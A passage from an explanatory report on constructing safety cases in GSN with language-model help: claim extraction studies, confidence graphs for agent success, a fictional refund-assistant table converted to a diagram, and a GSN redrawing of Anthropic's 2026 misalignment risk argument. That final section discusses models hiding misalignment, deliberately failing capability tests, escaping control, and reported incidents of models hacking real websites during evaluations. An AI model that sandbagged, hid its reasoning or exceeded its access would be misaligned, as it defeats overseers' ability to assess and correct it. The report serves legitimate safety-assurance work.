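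*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) is closer to the subject because its software looks for disclosures about AI in companies' annual reports. In a test on 474 passages, a language model found between 91% and 97% of the examples of each main type of disclosure. It also assigned labels that were not in the reference, though the researchers judged many of these valid. The test was somewhat favorable to the model, since one person wrote the reference labels and then reviewed them wherever the model disagreed. Labeling a passage is also easier than writing an accurate claim from it.

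*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written search summaries, tested extraction and verification separately. Extraction produced at least one wrong claim in 15 of 100 summaries. Verification, in which the software compared claims with the pages the summaries cited, had an estimated accuracy of 95.6%. A developer who quoted only the verification figure would leave out extraction errors.

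Models that write documentation for other AI models make mistakes too. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), 22 of 48 generated documents had at least one incorrect section. *MetaGAI* (2026), a benchmark for the same task, reports that models systematically left fields out even when most of what they wrote was accurate. A reviewer may have to reread the whole source document to find such omissions.

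### Working down from a top claim

The third route resembles the top-down method that Kelly developed for engineers. King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) use this route in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* to judge whether an AI agent has succeeded. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps with software tools. The top claim is that the agent accomplished its task, and the evidence is the log of what it did. The method borrows its ways of breaking down claims from GSN.

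Suppose the agent had to repair a function that calculates an average but skips the last number. The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model breaks down the top claim. It can divide a claim into parts, such as "The reported bug has been resolved" and "No new defects were introduced". It can also restate a general claim for the task, for example "The modified loop processes every intended index exactly once". No branch can have more than five of these moves.
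2. The model attaches evidence from the log to the lowest claims and cites the steps where it found it. It labels each item as supporting the claim, undermining it or leaving it unverified. If the repaired function gave the right answer at step 14, that supports the claim about the loop. If the agent later gave up trying to run the project's tests, the model records that as unverified.
3. A language model reads the evidence for each lowest claim and estimates the probability that the claim is true. It scores each claim in a separate request.
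4. A program multiplies these probabilities to estimate the probability of the top claim.

With c₁ to cₙ as the scores of the lowest claims and G as the top claim, the last step is:

Pr(G) ≈ c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

The multiplication assumes that a parent claim is true exactly when all its parts are true, whereas GSN requires only that the supporting goals imply the parent. The formula also assumes that the parts are independent given the log. If two claims each have a probability of 0.9, the formula gives 0.81 for both being true. The correct figure is 0.9 if they are always true or false together, and 0.8 if they are never both false.

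Because the scores are multiplied, many strong claims can produce a much lower total. In one run, an agent had to enroll an employee in health insurance. The claims about each part of the task scored between 0.93 and 0.96, but once the model also considered data integrity and company policy, the estimate for the whole task was 0.58.

### What the graphs improved

King and colleagues tested the method on 2,094 agent runs from three benchmarks, covering software repairs, office work and long tasks that require several skills. Automated checks had already established which runs succeeded. The table compares the method with simply asking the same language model, Qwen-3.8 27B, how likely the agent was to have succeeded.

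| Benchmark | Runs that succeeded | Calibration error, direct question | Calibration error, graph | Ranking score, direct question | Ranking score, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 73.3% | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym (office work) | 39.2% | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| SkillsBench (long tasks) | 48.9% | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Calibration error is the average gap between the estimated probability of success and the actual success rate, so lower is better. The ranking score is the chance that a successful run receives a higher estimate than a failed one, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The graphs brought the estimates much closer to the actual success rates and cost 4 to 7 cents per run. But they did little to help the model tell successful runs from failed ones, and on software tasks they made it worse at this.

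The improvement required more than drawing a graph. In a separate set of 495 runs, asking the model to think in terms of smaller claims gave a calibration error of 0.38. Building the graph and then asking for one overall score reduced the error only to 0.35, while scoring the lowest claims separately and multiplying the results reduced it to 0.10.

Part of this gain probably comes from correcting overconfidence, since multiplying probabilities lowers the overall estimate. King and colleagues also adjusted each method's estimates using runs with known outcomes. On office work, this cut the direct question's error from 0.49 to 0.16 and the graphs' error from 0.13 to 0.07, so the graphs were still more accurate, but by much less.

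A model can also give well-calibrated estimates but divide the claims poorly. King and colleagues had three language models judge 300 of the graphs. On software tasks, they judged the parts sufficient to establish their parent claim in 92% to 99% of cases for graphs by GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 67% to 82% for graphs by Qwen. Yet Qwen's graphs gave the better-calibrated estimates, with an error of 0.09 compared with 0.16 for GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anyone using the claims in a safety case therefore has to check the reasoning between them separately.

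An omission in the evidence can distort the estimates for the claims above it. In one case, an agent entered an invalid status for a support case, the system rejected it, and the agent corrected it and finished the task. The model recorded the rejection but not the correction. It gave the claim about following company policy a score of 0.10, which lowered the estimate for the whole task to 0.08. A person could trace the low estimate to the claim and the log entry, find the correction and overrule the estimate.

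### Finding evidence for a safety claim

A safety case author has a harder job than the model in these tests. King and colleagues gave the model a written definition of success for each type of task and a log that contained the evidence. For a claim such as "the press is acceptably safe", the author has to work out what counts as acceptably safe and search many documents for evidence. The author also has no automated check that can later show whether the claim was true.

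Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, tried this with real company files. They wanted to show that a wildfire-monitoring system met the EU Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products. Their agent started with a requirement from the act and a short product description. It searched the company's design documents, test reports and audit records, refined its searches based on what it found, then wrote an assurance case in the CAE format.

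The agent produced 70 cases with 356 items of evidence, and 307 of them (86%) named a source. This percentage doesn't measure how often the source supported the claim. Ikhwantri and colleagues suggest that the other 49 items point to gaps in the company's documentation. Some may, but the agent could also have missed a relevant file or made up the item.

A model can check claims less accurately with poor search results than with no evidence at all. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 judged 63 claims with 87% accuracy when given the right evidence, 81% when given none, and 38% when given passages from a simple keyword search. The drop was much smaller on a second set of claims, about climate, and a better search method might avoid it.

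The model may also leave out part of the argument before it starts searching. In *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering and found that models repeatedly missed rare hazards, produced duplicate or generic entries and relied on unstated assumptions. A missing hazard is especially serious on this route because the model never looks for evidence about it.

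Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose storing each generated statement with its sources, assumptions, checks and review status, and treating it as a candidate until a qualified person approves it. They have not yet tested the proposal. A claim database that followed it would need a review field separate from the claim's status.

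## Rendering a claim table as a GSN diagram

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group explains how to redraw a written safety case in GSN by hand. The author highlights each claim, assumption and item of evidence in color, works out how they connect, and draws the diagram. A claim database with an inference table already contains the elements and their connections, so a program can draw the diagram.

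### A refund assistant in ten rows

Suppose an online store wants to let its customer-service AI issue refunds without asking a person. This fictional claim table has ten rows:

| ID | Claim | Evidence | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | The assistant is acceptably safe to issue refunds in live chat | | C1 |
| G2 | With 95% confidence, the assistant makes unauthorized refunds in under 0.1% of live conversations | | C1, C2 |
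| G3 | No single refund exceeds $200 | | C1 |
| G4 | Staff can cancel a mistaken refund before the store pays it out | | C1 |
| G5 | With 95% confidence, the assistant makes unauthorized refunds in under 0.1% of conversations like those in the test | | C1, C2 |
| G6 | The test recorded no unauthorized refunds in 3,000 conversations | Test Report 4, section 2 | C1, C2 |
| G7 | The test would have recorded any unauthorized refund | Test Report 4, section 5 | C1, C2 |
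| G8 | The payment system rejects any refund above $200 | Payment audit, section 2 | C1 |
| G9 | Every refund goes through the payment system | Payment audit, section 2 | C1 |
| G10 | The assistant answers 90% of customers within five seconds | Speed report, section 1 | C1 |

C1 is version 3.2 of the assistant, and C2 is the refund policy, which defines an unauthorized refund. The inference table records how the claims support one another:

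| Inference | Conclusion | Premises | Reason for grouping them | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I1 | G1 | G2, G3, G4 | Limit how often mistakes happen, how large they are and whether staff can undo them | None |
| I2 | G2 | G5 | Extend the test result to live use | A1: The test conversations are representative of live conversations |
| I3 | G5 | G6, G7 | Calculate an upper bound from a count of zero | A2: The test conversations are independent of one another |
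| I4 | G3 | G8, G9 | None recorded | None |

G4 has no evidence and no premises, and no inference uses G10.

### From 3,000 test conversations to live use

A test with no unauthorized refunds doesn't show that the true rate is zero. Let p be the probability that the assistant makes an unauthorized refund in a conversation like those in the test. If the conversations are independent, the probability of a clean test is:

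Pr(no unauthorized refunds) = (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.000998

This bound is just under 0.1%, so the test supports G5. A single unauthorized refund would have raised it to about 0.16%, and the test would not have supported G5.

The calculation depends on A2, the assumption that the conversations are independent. Suppose the testers wrote 30 scripts and ran each one 100 times. If the assistant always handles the same script the same way, the test contains only 30 independent results. The upper bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%.

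G2 is about live conversations, which may include situations that the testers left out. Let q be the share of live conversations that involve such situations, and r the rate of unauthorized refunds in them. The overall live rate is:

(1 − q) × p + q × r

Suppose 2% of live customers send forged receipts and the assistant accepts 10% of them, but the test included no forged receipts. Even if p is zero, the live rate is 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.2%, which is twice the limit in G2 although G5 is true. The test gives no information about r, so the step from G5 to G2 needs A1, the assumption that the test conversations are representative.

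The store could replace this assumption with a supported goal by drawing the test conversations at random from its own chat records. That would help, but customers may behave differently once they learn that an AI can give them money.

### The conversion in ten steps

1. Validate the records. Each claim needs a unique identifier and a sentence that can be true or false. Every identifier in the inference table must exist in the claim table, and every evidence pointer must lead to a real document. A person also has to name the top goal, which is G1 here.
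2. Create a goal for each claim.
3. Create a solution for each evidence pointer and connect the goal to it. G8 and G9 cite the same section of the same document, so they share one circle. Evidence that contradicts a claim needs different symbols.
4. Add support links from each conclusion to its premises.
5. Where the table records a reason for the grouping, insert a strategy between the conclusion and its premises. I1, I2 and I3 become strategies S1, S2 and S3. I4 has no recorded reason, so G3 connects directly to G8 and G9.
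6. Attach each context element and assumption at the highest element it covers.
7. Mark goals and strategies without support as undeveloped. In this example, the converter marks G4.
8. Reject loops and illegal links. For example, if someone had listed Test Report 4 itself as a premise of I3, step 5 would have connected a strategy directly to a solution, which GSN does not permit.
9. List the orphan claims, meaning those that the converter cannot reach from G1 by following support links. G10 is the only one. Looking only for claims without a parent would find the top of a disconnected branch but miss everything beneath it.
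10. Lay out the graph.

In pseudocode, with the step numbers on the right:

```
convert(claims, inferences, contexts, top):
    stop if validation finds an error             # 1
    for c in claims:
        add_goal(c)                               # 2
    for c in claims:
        for e in c.evidence:
            support(c, solution_for(e))           # 3
    for i in inferences:
        source = i.conclusion
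        if i.reason:
            source = add_strategy(i.reason)       # 5
            support(i.conclusion, source)
        for p in i.premises:
            support(source, p)                    # 4
        for a in i.assumptions:
            in_context(source, a)                 # 6
    for x in contexts:
        for g in highest(x.covers):
            in_context(g, x)                      # 6
    for n in goals_and_strategies:
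        if n has no support:
            mark_undeveloped(n)                   # 7
    stop if there is a loop or an illegal link    # 8
    orphans = goals not reachable from top        # 9
    draw(top and everything below it)             # 10
    return orphans, undeveloped
```

The function `solution_for` reuses an existing circle if the evidence location is the same. The function `highest` determines which goals each context attaches to. A goal qualifies if the context covers it and every goal below it. The converter attaches the context to each qualifying goal that has no qualifying parent, and the goals below inherit it. C1 covers every claim, so it goes on G1. C2 covers G2, G5, G6 and G7 but not G1, so it goes on G2.

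Sometimes no attachment point matches the table. If the table listed C2 for G2, G5 and G6 but not for G7, attaching C2 to G2 would also apply it to G7. The converter should report the mismatch, because the omission may be a mistake or G7 may use "unauthorized" in a different sense.

A person should also check any two inferences with the same conclusion, because the author may have meant them as alternatives, but GSN treats all their premises as necessary. Any assumption recorded without a reason needs checking too, because the converter has to attach it to the conclusion, where its scope may be too broad.

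### The resulting structure

The converter produces this structure:

- Goal G1: The assistant is acceptably safe to issue refunds in live chat
  - Context C1: Assistant version 3.2
  - Strategy S1: Argument by limiting how often mistakes happen, how large they are and whether staff can undo them
    - Goal G2: With 95% confidence, the assistant makes unauthorized refunds in under 0.1% of live conversations
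      - Context C2: Refund policy
      - Strategy S2: Argument by extending the test result to live use
        - Assumption A1: The test conversations are representative of live conversations
        - Goal G5: With 95% confidence, the assistant makes unauthorized refunds in under 0.1% of conversations like those in the test
          - Strategy S3: Argument by calculating an upper bound from a count of zero
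            - Assumption A2: The test conversations are independent of one another
            - Goal G6: The test recorded no unauthorized refunds in 3,000 conversations
              - Solution Sn1: Test Report 4, section 2
            - Goal G7: The test would have recorded any unauthorized refund
              - Solution Sn2: Test Report 4, section 5
    - Goal G3: No single refund exceeds $200
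      - Goal G8: The payment system rejects any refund above $200
        - Solution Sn3: Payment audit, section 2
      - Goal G9: Every refund goes through the payment system
        - Solution Sn3 (the same circle)
    - Goal G4: Staff can cancel a mistaken refund before the store pays it out (undeveloped)

Orphan claims: G10.

The two tables have become 19 elements with 19 connections. G10 may be irrelevant to safety, or somebody may have forgotten to record the claim it supports. The converter cannot distinguish these cases, so it should list G10 rather than delete it.

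In the standard, the mark on G4 means that the author left out the support on purpose, but the converter adds it whenever support is missing, even if the evidence exists and a language model failed to record it. Whoever maintains the store should therefore review the marked goals before treating them as planned work.

### Writing the diagram as text for gsn2x

Drawing software can handle the last step. gsn2x's *Basic usage*, the manual for a command-line drawing program, describes how to turn a text file into a GSN image. SCSC, the club that publishes the GSN standard, lists gsn2x among its GSN tools as an open-source project. The files use YAML, a plain-text format of names, colons and indents. Part of the refund argument looks like this:

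```yaml
G2:
  text: With 95% confidence, the assistant makes unauthorized refunds in under 0.1% of live conversations
  supportedBy: [S2]
  inContextOf: [C2]

C2:
  text: Refund policy

S2:
  text: Argument by extending the test result to live use
  supportedBy: [G5]
  inContextOf: [A1]

A1:
  text: The test conversations are representative of live conversations

G4:
  text: Staff can cancel a mistaken refund before the store pays it out
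  undeveloped: true
  author: Language model, checked by a safety engineer
```

The letters at the start of an identifier give the element's type, as gsn2x's *Syntax in YAML* explains. Users can add lines that are not part of GSN, such as the `author` line, to any element, and gsn2x shows them in the image only on request. A converter can therefore keep each claim's author and date in the same file as the argument. Because the file is plain text, a reviewer can also compare two versions line by line after the store regenerates the diagram.

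gsn2x repeats several of the converter's checks, looking for missing elements, loops, duplicate identifiers, extra top-level elements and parts of the argument that it cannot reach from the top. If the converter had left G10 in the file, gsn2x would have reported a second top-level element. It also warns about any goal that has neither support nor an `undeveloped` line. The converter adds that line automatically, so the warning never appears, which is another reason to print the list of marked goals.

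The manual says that a `supportedBy` list may contain goals, strategies and solutions, but doesn't state the rule that a strategy may not list a solution. The converter should therefore check that rule itself.

gsn2x places the top element first and its supporting elements on the rows below. It places each element only after everything that refers to it, so Sn3 goes below both G8 and G9. It sorts each row alphabetically by identifier. In a large table, this would put G10 to the left of G2, so zero-padded identifiers such as G02 work better.

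Large diagrams may still need adjusting by hand. The developer tried to automate the whole layout in version 2, then let users control where elements go in version 3. Version 4 improved the automatic placement, but the manual still explains how to untangle badly laid-out diagrams.

### Denney and Pai's requirements tables

Researchers were converting tables to GSN before language models could write the claims. Denney and Pai's *A Lightweight Methodology for Safety Case Assembly* (2012) did this with tables of hazards and requirements for the Swift, an experimental electric drone at NASA's Ames Research Center. The engineers already maintained these tables, and Denney and Pai wanted to spare them from maintaining a separate safety case.

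| Content of the table cell | GSN element |
|---|---|
| Hazard, cause or requirement | Goal |
| Way of reducing the hazard, or method of verification | Strategy |
| Document with the verification result | Solution |
| Source of the requirement, or the part of the aircraft it applies to | Context |

One hazard was that the motor could overheat. The hazard table gave insufficient airflow as a cause and monitoring as the way to deal with it. A linked requirement stated that the autopilot system must be able to monitor the temperature, and engineers would verify this with a checklist. With the wording slightly simplified, the conversion produced this branch:

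- Goal: Motor overheating is mitigated
  - Strategy: Argument over identified causes
    - Assumption: Causes have been completely and correctly identified to the extent possible
    - Goal: Insufficient airflow is managed
      - Strategy: Argument by monitoring
        - Goal: The autopilot system can monitor engine and motor controller temperature
          - Strategy: Argument by checklist
            - Goal: (to be filled in)
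              - Solution: Pre-flight checklist

The blank goal is the evidence assertion, which a person still had to write because the tables listed the checklist but not what it showed.

The conversion also added an assumption that was not in the tables. It repeats this assumption in the same words wherever the table lists causes, whether or not anyone has checked that the list is complete. The step from monitoring the airflow problem to managing it is weak, because measuring a motor's temperature does not lower it. The argument also needs a claim that the pilot or the software will respond in time.

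Denney and Pai marked almost every generated goal and strategy as undeveloped rather than assume that engineers had already checked the tables for completeness. This makes readers less likely to mistake the output for a finished argument, but they can no longer use the mark to pick out claims like G4 that have no support at all.

Their method can also carry changes from the diagram back to the tables. In one example, an engineer adds to the diagram two checks for incorrect programming of the motor controller, one before the software runs and one during operation. The method then adds corresponding entries to the hazard and requirements tables. Some changes, such as adding a justification, need a new column. A claim database also needs a way to take in changes from the diagram, because otherwise the next conversion would overwrite any correction that a reviewer made only in the diagram.

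### AdvoCATE

Denney and Pai later developed the Assurance Case Automation Toolset (AdvoCATE), which NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020) describes as a response to the growing use of assurance cases. The tool builds arguments by filling in argument patterns, which are reusable goal structures with blanks for the details of a particular system.

Denney and Pai's *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development* explains how AdvoCATE fills a pattern from a table. Each column corresponds to a blank in the pattern, and each row contains the values for one path through the pattern. A row also gives a "join point", the place in the diagram where its branch attaches. In the Swift's hazard table, for example, one row creates a goal about parts coming loose. Two later rows use that goal as their join point and add separate branches about fastener design and pre-flight checks.

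Their colleagues at NASA Ames used this method to turn more than 500 safety requirements for a model of a twin-engine aircraft into an argument with over 2,000 elements. Drawing that many by hand would be slow and prone to copying errors.

Automation can also copy errors into the diagram. In the published example, the hazard table lists a requirement as RF.166, but the table used to fill the pattern lists it as RG.166. The second table also puts one of the hazard's causes in the column for failure modes. Both mistakes appear in the finished diagram. Checking every identifier against the original table, as in step 1, would catch the first. The second produces a well-formed goal, so someone would have to compare its meaning with the source to catch it.

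AdvoCATE's formal definition of an argument is stricter than the standard's, requiring a strategy between any two goals and allowing each element only one parent. Denney and Pai found that real arguments often break these rules, so users can set the tool to report violations as warnings rather than errors. With this setting, the refund argument would produce warnings about the direct links from G3 to G8 and G9 and about the shared solution Sn3.

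Denney and Pai require the extra strategies so that authors explain why the lower goals support the higher one. This is a good habit for people, but a converter that had to fill in every strategy would have to invent reasons that nobody recorded. The missing reasoning does little harm for G3, because the conclusion follows if every refund goes through the payment system and the system rejects those above $200.

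### Templates for repeated arguments

Large tables often repeat the same reasoning. If the store expanded to 40 countries, each with its own refund limit, the argument would gain 40 nearly identical branches, one for each country's version of G8. In this situation, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group permits a template argument, which shows the structure once and takes the details from a table of "instantiation data".

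A template for the refund limits might look like this, with the blanks in curly brackets:

- Goal G8-{code}: The payment system rejects any refund above {limit} in {country}
  - Goal G11-{code}: The audit found that the payment system rejected every test refund above {limit} in {country}
    - Solution Sn3-{code}: Payment audit, section {section}

The table supplies the values:

| Country | Code | Limit | Section |
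|---|---|---|---|
| United States | US | $200 | 2 |
| Canada | CA | C$275 | 3 |
| Ireland | IE | €180 | To be decided |

With all 40 countries, the full diagram would need 120 elements for this part of the argument, while the template needs three, plus a symbol above the top goal that refers readers to the table.

Normally an author has to fill in every blank before delivering an argument. The working group allows templates as an exception, under these conditions:

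- The published template may not contain undeveloped elements.
- The data must settle every blank, including which optional parts apply, how many times each repeated part occurs and which alternatives the author has chosen. The row for Ireland fails this condition.
- If the template ends in something other than a solution, that last element must exist elsewhere in the argument. If it comes from another module, a separate part of the safety case, that module must list it among the elements it shares.
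- Filling in the template must produce a structure that follows all the core GSN rules. The codes in the table keep the identifiers unique.

The working group's example covers how software could contribute to hazards on an aircraft. Three cells about the braking system contain "TBD", and the table does not specify whether an optional context element applies. The working group points out both gaps and notes that such a table would be invalid in a published argument. It also warns that a reader may be unable to tell whether an author left a cell blank on purpose.

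Inserting values into a sentence can also produce bad English. One completed goal in the same example contains "Fuel pump management to hazard 'Fuel Starvation' is acceptably managed". The blank template would look fine, so authors should also read a few completed goals.

A template is a special case of an argument pattern. Patterns can contain optional branches, repeated branches and choices between kinds of support, and may leave parts of the argument unfinished. The working group requires authors to publish a description with each pattern, including when it applies and what work remains after using it. In *A Formal Basis for Safety Case Patterns*, Denney and Pai define patterns formally because, they say, earlier descriptions were only informal and left little opportunity to fill patterns in automatically.

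A reviewer has to judge the reasoning in a template only once, but any error in that reasoning is repeated for all 40 countries. The converter must expand the template before sending it to gsn2x, which does not support GSN's pattern symbols.

### Splitting a large diagram

A converter can draw thousands of elements, which is too many to read on one page. The simplest remedy is an off-diagram link. The author cuts the drawing at a goal or strategy, adds a small shaded triangle to that element, and puts an exact copy of the element at the top of the next diagram. For example, G2 could appear at the bottom of the main refund diagram and at the top of a second diagram containing the test results. The cuts change only the drawing, so a program can choose them by size.

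An author can also split the argument itself into modules that different teams can maintain. Suppose the store's finance team maintains the argument that staff can cancel mistaken refunds. The main diagram would then support G4 with an away goal, which repeats a claim from another module and names that module. The main diagram cannot develop the away goal further, because the argument supporting it belongs in the finance team's module.

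An author who adds an away goal also asserts that the two modules have compatible contexts. The working group gives the example of a claim that must hold seven days a week but has support covering only Monday to Friday. The same mismatch could easily occur here. If the finance team works only on weekdays, its argument may be sound but would not support G4 for an assistant that issues refunds on Sundays. A converter can check that the away goal exists and that its wording matches the original, but a person usually has to check that the contexts agree.

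gsn2x treats each file as a module and can draw each one separately, all of them together, or just the connections between them. One file can also supply the support for a goal that another file leaves undeveloped, so the finance team could complete G4 without editing the main file. Like OntoGSN, the program requires identifiers to be unique across all modules, so the converter may have to add a prefix for each team.

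AdvoCATE offers another way to shorten a diagram. It can collapse a branch into one element, which the user can reopen to see the details. If anything inside is undeveloped, Denney and Pai treat the collapsed element as undeveloped too. A user could therefore collapse the whole refund argument without hiding that G4 still lacks support.

### Missing parent goals and insufficient support

The refund table converts neatly because somebody has already written the higher goals and the inferences. If a language model had extracted claims only from the test report, the payment audit and the speed report, the table would contain G6 to G10, with no top goal and nothing to connect them. The converter could not derive G1, G2, G3 or G5 from these rows.

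Design models can supply some of the missing structure. In *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation*, Ramakrishna, Hartsell and colleagues (2020) tested this idea on a small remote-control car with automatic emergency braking. Their tool starts with a top claim and uses models of the car's functions and components to divide it into smaller claims. For each claim, the tool searches a table of evidence and divides the claim again only if the evidence is insufficient. The table also records the conditions under which the evidence applies. For instance, the camera worked best in bright, even light.

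A human expert still had to write the top claim, which was meant to be that the car behind always keeps at least a minimum distance from the car in front. But the formula in the paper has the inequality reversed, so it describes a car at or below the minimum distance. A program that started from this formula could build a well-formed argument for the wrong claim. Ramakrishna and colleagues also leave the developer to decide when there is enough evidence.

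The converter cannot check whether premises are sufficient to support a claim either. It draws G2, G3 and G4 beneath G1 because I1 lists them as premises, and GSN allows every link. But G2 limits only the share of conversations with unauthorized refunds, and G3 limits only the size of each refund, so neither limits the number of refunds in a conversation. A customer who fooled the assistant could collect $200 thirty times in one chat, and both goals could still be true.

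The store could fix this by adding a goal that the assistant can issue only one refund per conversation. If G2, G3 and the new goal are true, the store could expect fewer than 50 unauthorized refunds per 50,000 conversations, a month's volume in this example, worth less than $10,000 in total. The store would still have to decide whether that loss is acceptable, and whether "acceptably safe" also means that the assistant must not refuse refunds that customers are owed. The table has no row about wrongly refused refunds, so no version of the diagram would show that a claim about them is missing.

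## A published AI risk argument redrawn in GSN

The refund assistant is fictional, and its table converts neatly to GSN. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is real, and Anthropic did not write it with GSN in mind. The 186-page report covers catastrophic risks from misalignment, from automated research and development, and from chemical and biological weapons. It sets out the misalignment argument as eight numbered claims, so that argument is already close to a claim table. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz of the newsletter thezvi goes through the claims and the sentences that connect them, and objects to several.

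The argument covers Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model, Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2.

Anthropic calls a computation inside a model misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has published for Claude. Honest mistakes do not count. The argument also depends on these distinctions:

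- Misalignment is *known* if Anthropic has reason to think it exists, and otherwise *unknown*.
- *Pervasive* misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs. *Context-dependent* misalignment appears only in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss.
- *Severe* misalignment could contribute to one of eight listed pathways to catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or escaping the company's control.
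- *Engineered* misalignment is the deliberate work of a person or an AI. All other misalignment is *naturally emerging*.

### How the claims combine

Anthropic defines risk as the total catastrophic harm to be expected from misaligned computations after efforts to prevent it. It divides this total into three parts:

R = R(covered) + R(other) + R(engineered)

The covered part is naturally emerging misalignment that causes harm through the eight pathways. "Other" is naturally emerging misalignment that causes harm in some other way. Anthropic then divides the covered part by kind of misalignment:

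R(covered) = R(known) + R(pervasive) + R(context-dependent)

The last two terms refer to unknown, severe misalignment. Each of the three terms is a product:

R = P × H × U

P is the probability that the misalignment occurs, H is the expected harm if it does, and U is the share of that harm that Anthropic fails to prevent. Mowshowitz calls these steps accounting identities. They are true by definition, but nobody knows how to measure the quantities in them. The claims supply verbal estimates instead:

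| Claim | Paraphrase | Part of the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The models are unlikely to be good at deliberately undermining oversight ("strong covert capabilities") | None directly |
| 2 | The misalignment Anthropic knows about has low expected harm | P × H, known |
| 3 | Severe pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has missed is very unlikely | P, pervasive |
| 4 | Severe context-dependent misalignment that Anthropic has missed has low expected harm, though Anthropic is less confident of this than of Claim 3 | P × H, context-dependent |
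| 5 | Anthropic is likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | U, known and context-dependent |
| 6 | Anthropic is somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | U, pervasive |
| 7 | The threat modeling is sufficient | R(other) |
| 8 | Engineered misalignment poses a low risk | R(engineered) |

No claim estimates H for pervasive misalignment.

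### The argument as a goal structure

In the structure below, G1 to G8 are Anthropic's eight claims, and numbers such as G3.1 are sub-claims. The list omits Claim 4's sub-claims because they mostly repeat those of Claim 3 in weaker form.

- Goal G0: The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the covered models is low
  - Context C1: Mythos 5 and Model 2
  - Context C2: Anthropic's definitions of risk and misalignment
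  - Context C3: Events up to July 15, 2026
  - Justification J1: The rating is "low" rather than "very low" because recent incidents have increased Anthropic's uncertainty
  - Strategy S1: Argument by dividing the risk by origin and pathway
    - Context C4: List of eight pathways
    - Goal G9: The covered risk is low
      - Strategy S2: Argument over three kinds of misalignment, using probability, harm and the share not prevented
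        - Goal G10: The risk from known misalignment is low
          - Goal G2: Its expected harm is low
            - Goal G1: The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities
              - Goal G14: The models did poorly in tests of hiding their reasoning and actions
                - Solution Sn1: Results of covert-capability tests
            - Goal G15: The incident transcripts that Anthropic has not yet reviewed reveal nothing worse (undeveloped)
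          - Goal G5: Anthropic is likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment
            - Goal G5.1: This holds for reversible harm from use inside Anthropic
            - Goal G5.2: Deliberate underperformance is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic could catch it
            - Goal G5.3: This holds for irreversible harm from use inside Anthropic
            - Goal G5.4: Use outside Anthropic carries less risk
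        - Goal G11: The risk from unknown pervasive misalignment is low
          - Goal G3: Such misalignment is very unlikely
            - Goal G3.1: Similar earlier models showed no sign of it
              - Goal G1 (the same goal)
            - Goal G3.2: Models that researchers deliberately made misaligned behaved conspicuously
            - Goal G3.3: Misalignment that first appears after deployment is highly unlikely
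            - Goal G3.4: Alignment assessments would probably have revealed it
          - Goal G13: The harm it could cause is limited (undeveloped)
          - Goal G6: Anthropic is somewhat likely to prevent the harm
            - Goal G1 (the same goal)
        - Goal G12: The risk from unknown context-dependent misalignment is low
          - Goal G4: Its expected harm is low
            - Goal G1 (the same goal)
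          - Goal G5 (the same goal)
    - Goal G7: The threat modeling is sufficient
    - Goal G8: The risk from engineered misalignment is low

Anthropic states the eight claims, the sub-claims, the two divisions of the risk and the conclusion about covered risk. The GSN version adds G10, G11 and G12, which give each kind of misalignment its own subtotal. It also adds G14, an evidence assertion that separates the test results from the conclusion Anthropic draws from them.

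The two undeveloped goals are additions too. G13 stands in for the missing estimate of harm. G15 is there because Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5 at the UK's AI Security Institute. An author could remove G13 by assuming the worst possible harm, but G3 would then need to state a probability small enough to keep the risk low even in that case.

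J1 is a good use of a GSN justification because it explains the wording of the top goal and is not a premise from which the rating follows. According to Anthropic, the change from "very low" reflects uncertainty after companies disclosed how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

### The goal that most of the others need

Claim 1 has no term in the calculation, but it has more parents in the diagram than any other goal. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. They would fail because much of the argument treats the lack of observed misalignment as evidence that there is none.

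Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has severe pervasive misalignment, and that Anthropic's checks would miss it one time in five. If the checks find nothing, and never raise false alarms, the probability falls to:

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2%

A model that could always hide its misalignment would pass every check. The 0.2 would become 1, the probability would stay at 10%, and the clean results would provide no information.

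The evidence for Claim 1 has the same weakness. A model with strong covert capabilities might recognize a test of those capabilities and deliberately fail it. Mowshowitz raises this objection but still thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now.

Anthropic's checks can also miss behavior that nobody is hiding. Mowshowitz points out that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during Anthropic's evaluations, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a large review prompted by events at OpenAI. These incidents weaken G3.1, which assumes that Anthropic would have noticed serious misbehavior in earlier models. They do not contradict Claim 1, because the models may not have tried to hide what they did.

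### When "low" and "low" do not add up to "low"

A GSN goal can contain a graded term such as "very unlikely". The goal "Severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" is true or false once somebody defines that term. The difficulty is in connecting the goals, because the lower goals together have to imply the higher one.

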